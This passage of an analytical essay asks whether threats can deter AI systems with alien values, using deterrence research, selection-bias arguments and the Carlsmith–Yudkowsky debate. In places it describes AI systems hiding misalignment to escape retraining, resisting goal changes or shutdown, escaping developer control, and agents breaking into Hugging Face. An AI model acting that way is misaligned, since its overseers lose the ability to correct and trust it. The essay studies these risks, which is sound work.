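2. An AI with alien values does not share that biology.
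3. Without it an opponent is harder to deter, and AI has no other features that make up for the loss.
4. So AI systems with alien values will be harder to deter than people are.

Both conclusions could be true, since an AI might be harder to deter than Hamas and still hold back fairly often. Each argument depends most on its third premise, which applies the evidence about people to AI. But the optimist's claim that threats and defences restrained many fanatics also needs checking, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence.

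### Attacks that never happened

If a threat persuades a group to call off a bombing, there is no bombing to count, just as if the group had never planned one. Researchers have therefore tended to study crises, in which one side has made a visible move and the other has responded.

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, describes a long dispute over which crises count as cases of deterrence and how many were successes. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state tried to protect another from attack, and counted 34 successes. Lebow and Stein reviewed much the same history using the same definition of deterrence, but accepted only ten cases as genuine and found at most two successes.

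Fearon argues that the disagreement came from a gap in the theory. General deterrence keeps a state from starting a crisis, while immediate deterrence makes it back down once it has started one. A state that starts a crisis even though it expects a fight must want the prize badly, so a further warning is unlikely to stop it. A state that expected an easy win may give up at the first sign of resistance. Warnings during a crisis should therefore fail most often when they are most believable.

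The invented numbers below show how misleading this can be. Each defender faces 100 potential attackers, of whom 90 are opportunists and 10 are strongly committed.

| | Defender whom others expect to back down | Defender whom others expect to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 45 | 2 |
| Committed attackers who start a crisis | 10 | 8 |
| Crises that end when the defender issues a warning | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
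| Attacks | 19 | 8 |

A historian who studied only the crises would conclude that the tougher defender was much worse at deterrence, even though it suffered fewer than half as many attacks.

Fearon's own examples both involve Germany. In 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no American resistance. President Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914, the German chancellor apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, and backed Austria's ultimatum anyway. Russia's mobilisation then convinced the Germans that Russia would fight, but didn't stop them. These examples illustrate Fearon's reasoning rather than test it, but the reasoning seems sound.

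Studies of Northern Ireland and Israel measured what happened when governments punished groups that were already fighting despite ordinary threats. The studies don't count people who considered taking up arms but decided against it. Their discouraging results for punishment may therefore understate how well the general threat of prison deters people.

### Choosing and naming the cases

Other ways of choosing cases make deterrence look better than it is. Trager and Zagorcheva use the Moro Islamic Liberation Front to illustrate how coercion can work, so it is probably among the more successful examples. They also leave aside the wider dispute about whether deterrence works between states.

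*Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) is the best-known attack on this way of choosing evidence. Achen and Snidal criticized scholars who had studied crises in depth and concluded that rational deterrence theory was wrong. They called the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless", though they thought case studies were essential for coming up with theories.

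Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, use imaginary cases to show how large the bias can be. Across all the cases, each extra point on the cause goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. If a researcher keeps only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, the figure drops to 0.18. Someone who studies only wars and near-wars is likewise prone to underestimate the effect of what usually prevents war.

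Including too many cases can also understate an effect. Achen and Snidal imagine a study in which sharing a superpower ally cuts the chance of war between two countries by 10 per cent. If half the pairs of countries never had any hostile intentions, the alliance does nothing for them, and the real effect on the others is 20 per cent. Similarly, in tests of AI, averaging in many models that would never cheat anyway can make a warning look less effective than it is.

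Even a single event can be hard to classify. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held with American support, but did not invade it. Achen and Snidal note that one study counted this as a success for deterrence and another as a failure, while a third left it out because the crisis was not acute enough.

Sin describes how scholars writing about terrorism after 2001 broadened the meaning of "deterrence" from threats of retaliation to almost any influence on a group's decisions, including information campaigns that turn the public against it. He thinks the wider concept is useful if people say precisely which act they want to stop and how. But he warns against confusing deterrence with defeat. If a missile kills a group's only bomb-maker and the group switches to guns, it may have lost the ability to make bombs rather than been deterred from using them.

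Sin also imagines a strike on a hardline leader, after which the remaining leaders consider giving up violence. He treats this as a possible way to deter terrorism, but those leaders may have been more moderate all along. In that case the strike changed who made the decisions without changing what anyone feared. Developers do something similar when they retrain a model that has misbehaved.

A success credited to deterrence may have come from a threat, a physical barrier, imprisonment or preaching, and these don't carry over to AI equally well. A physical barrier has an obvious counterpart in a locked server, but preaching works only on listeners who respect the preacher. Optimists can fairly say that some threats and many defences kept some supposed fanatics from some acts, often only for a while. This refutes the claim that nobody can deter such people, but it is a limited basis for predictions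 about AI.

### Where AI differs from human fanatics

People know a good deal about what other people fear because they fear it themselves. The Israeli agent who telephoned a merchant in Gaza about his son did not need to study the merchant's beliefs first. An AI has no children and doesn't get hungry, and if its values are alien, someone has to find out what it would hate to lose. It probably needs resources, which is a useful but much vaguer clue. This uncertainty makes it harder to choose a punishment that would deter an AI, but it hardly affects deterrence by denial.

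Shared biology also hinders deterrence, which the pessimistic argument leaves out. Curfews and other punishments can bring in recruits because people feel humiliated and want revenge, and offers of money for sacred land made some people angrier. An AI without pride might consider only how a sanction affects its goals. However, the language models behind today's agents learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human resentment as well as human caution.

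Human groups contain doubters. If ten people must all go through with a plot and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of backing out, the plot goes ahead only 35 per cent of the time. If ten copies of an AI had the same chance of backing out but always decided alike, they would go ahead 90 per cent of the time. Real copies differ somewhat because they see different things, and one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack paused until another told it to carry on. Still, a deterrer can count much less on a member of the group backing out when the members are copies of an AI.

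Copying also helps the AI by making deletion less of a loss and allowing many more attempts. But it lets researchers give the same model the same choice a thousand times, with and without a threat, and estimate how many misdeeds the threat prevented. Huth and Russett could not rerun Germany's decisions in this way. A warning or correction that works on one copy will also probably work on most of the others, whereas talking one bomber out of an attack doesn't change his comrades' minds.

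The most helpful difference between AI and human adversaries is that developers partly determine what an AI values, whereas no government had a say in what bin Laden wanted. Training can reduce the need for deterrence by producing a system that doesn't want to misbehave, or it can make the system care about something known, such as a high score, that people can use to influence it. Researchers may also be able to examine a model's internal workings, though they understand only part of them.

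This advantage could disappear. According to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a smart AI would by default stop its developers from changing its goals if it found a way. Correction also works as a filter, rather like Fearon's crises. Developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, so any misaligned models that remain will tend to be those that hid their misalignment best, which makes a clean test record weaker evidence than it appears.

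Finally, an AI may become too powerful for any threat to reach it. Al-Qaeda, North Korea and Mao's China all stayed within reach of military attack, and none of them could become many times more capable in a year. Human history is therefore little guide to an opponent more powerful than anyone who might punish it. This is the strongest point on the pessimistic side because it affects every kind of deterrence. Better security and threats to suppliers also stop working against a system that can get past any defence and supply itself.

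While developers still control an AI, they can train and test it as often as they like, which probably makes up for its lack of human biology. They can no longer do either once it has escaped their control.

### How much the human record should change a reader's mind

Someone who is unsure whether AI resembles the human cases should still learn from them, but less than she would if she were certain. Say she is 40 per cent confident that threats could restrain a particular AI with strange values. After reading the history, she decides that she would be 70 per cent confident if the AI were just like a human fanatic. She puts the probability that they are alike in the relevant ways at 0.3, and thinks the history is uninformative if they are not. Her new confidence should be

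0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 per cent

She has moved 9 points instead of 30, or a little under a third of the way.

She should discount evidence of failure by the same proportion. If the failures of punishment would have lowered her estimate from 40 to 20 per cent for a human opponent, they should lower it only to 34 per cent for the AI. A pessimist therefore can't give human failures full weight while dismissing human successes because machines are different. He can argue that the differences make AI harder to deter, but that is a reason to start below 40 per cent, not to give the human evidence more weight.

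The chance that a case resembles the historical ones depends on who is being threatened. The managers of a cloud company are people, so for threats against them it might be 0.9, and the same reader should raise her estimate from 40 to 67 per cent. For an AI that could take over easily, the chance might be close to zero, and she should then ignore the history and judge by what the AI can do and what its goals seem to be.

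The calculation also assumes that the 70 per cent is right. If she thinks careful selection of cases explains much of the success, she might lower it to 60 per cent, which would reduce her answer for the AI to 46 per cent. Doubts about the human evidence matter less here than doubts about how closely the AI resembles people, because her estimate of that resemblance already cuts the effect of the evidence by more than two thirds.

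### How human-like safe motives must be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that current methods will produce AIs with strange values, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training.

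In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) finds it quite plausible that AIs will have alien motives but denies that this makes disaster nearly certain. He calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, so even an AI that wants only paperclips has human-like motives if its concept of a paperclip is the same as ours.

Carlsmith's argument depends on what people want the AI to do. An AI that shaped the whole future according to its own values would need almost exactly the right ones, because pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the limit could leave out something essential. He doesn't want anyone to build such a system. He wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, and he thinks they could do this with rather odd motives.

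He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two AIs will behave differently in some situations, but they may still act alike whenever a lie would be dangerous, just as two honest people can disagree about a far-fetched example and both be trustworthy witnesses. Similarly, programs that recognise cats in photographs make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough to use on new pictures.

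This kind of safety is different from deterrence. In the rule R > qG − pL, a threat works through pL and disappears if the AI can't be caught. A dislike of the act itself doesn't depend on getting caught. Calling it D, the AI refrains when

R > qG − pL − D

If success is certain and worth 100 to an AI, punishment is impossible and the best permitted option is worth 15, a dislike of dishonesty with a strength of 90 is enough to prevent a dishonest act, because it reduces the act's value to 10. But if the AI finds another route that has a 90 per cent chance of success and doesn't count as dishonest, that route is worth 90 and the AI will take it. Carlsmith regards such routes as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is getting the strength of the dislike right, since an AI with too much of it would be too cautious to be useful.

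Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered part of this on their book's website. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that even if current AIs behave strangely only in extreme cases, a superintelligent AI would face such cases all the time, because it would have options that nobody had ever had before. They compare this with food, where most of what people can eat today would have been extreme by their ancestors' standards, and tastes that once suited the available food now lead people to ice cream.

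Carlsmith replies that the jump need not be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no real opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. He is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research and which people could still partly control. His reply is a good one for those systems, if developers are patient enough to work that way, but it does much less to address the worry about superintelligence.

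The two sides also disagree about what the behaviour of current models shows. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe but don't learn from the more common good behaviour. In the comments on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, one reader answered that a selfish AI that can't yet escape would be expected to behave well too. The reader has a point, since a model that was deterred only temporarily would have the same good record.

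Carlsmith observed in November 2025 that when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following July roughly fit that description, since many were trying to pass a test or help other agents. This is some evidence against very alien motives, but agents with understandable motives were still dangerous.

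Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, would avoid the question by giving AI no values of its own. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that the only safe design is an AI that defers completely to its human operators and doesn't care whether they modify it or shut it down. Threatening to punish such an AI would have no effect, because it would have no interests of its own to protect. Its operators wouldn't need to deter it, but other people might need to deter the operators.

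Carlsmith's optimism has limits too. He writes that relying on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous" if their drives are alien, and that people should try very hard to avoid it. He hopes that earlier, weaker AIs will help researchers learn to build more powerful ones whose motives people can understand and control.
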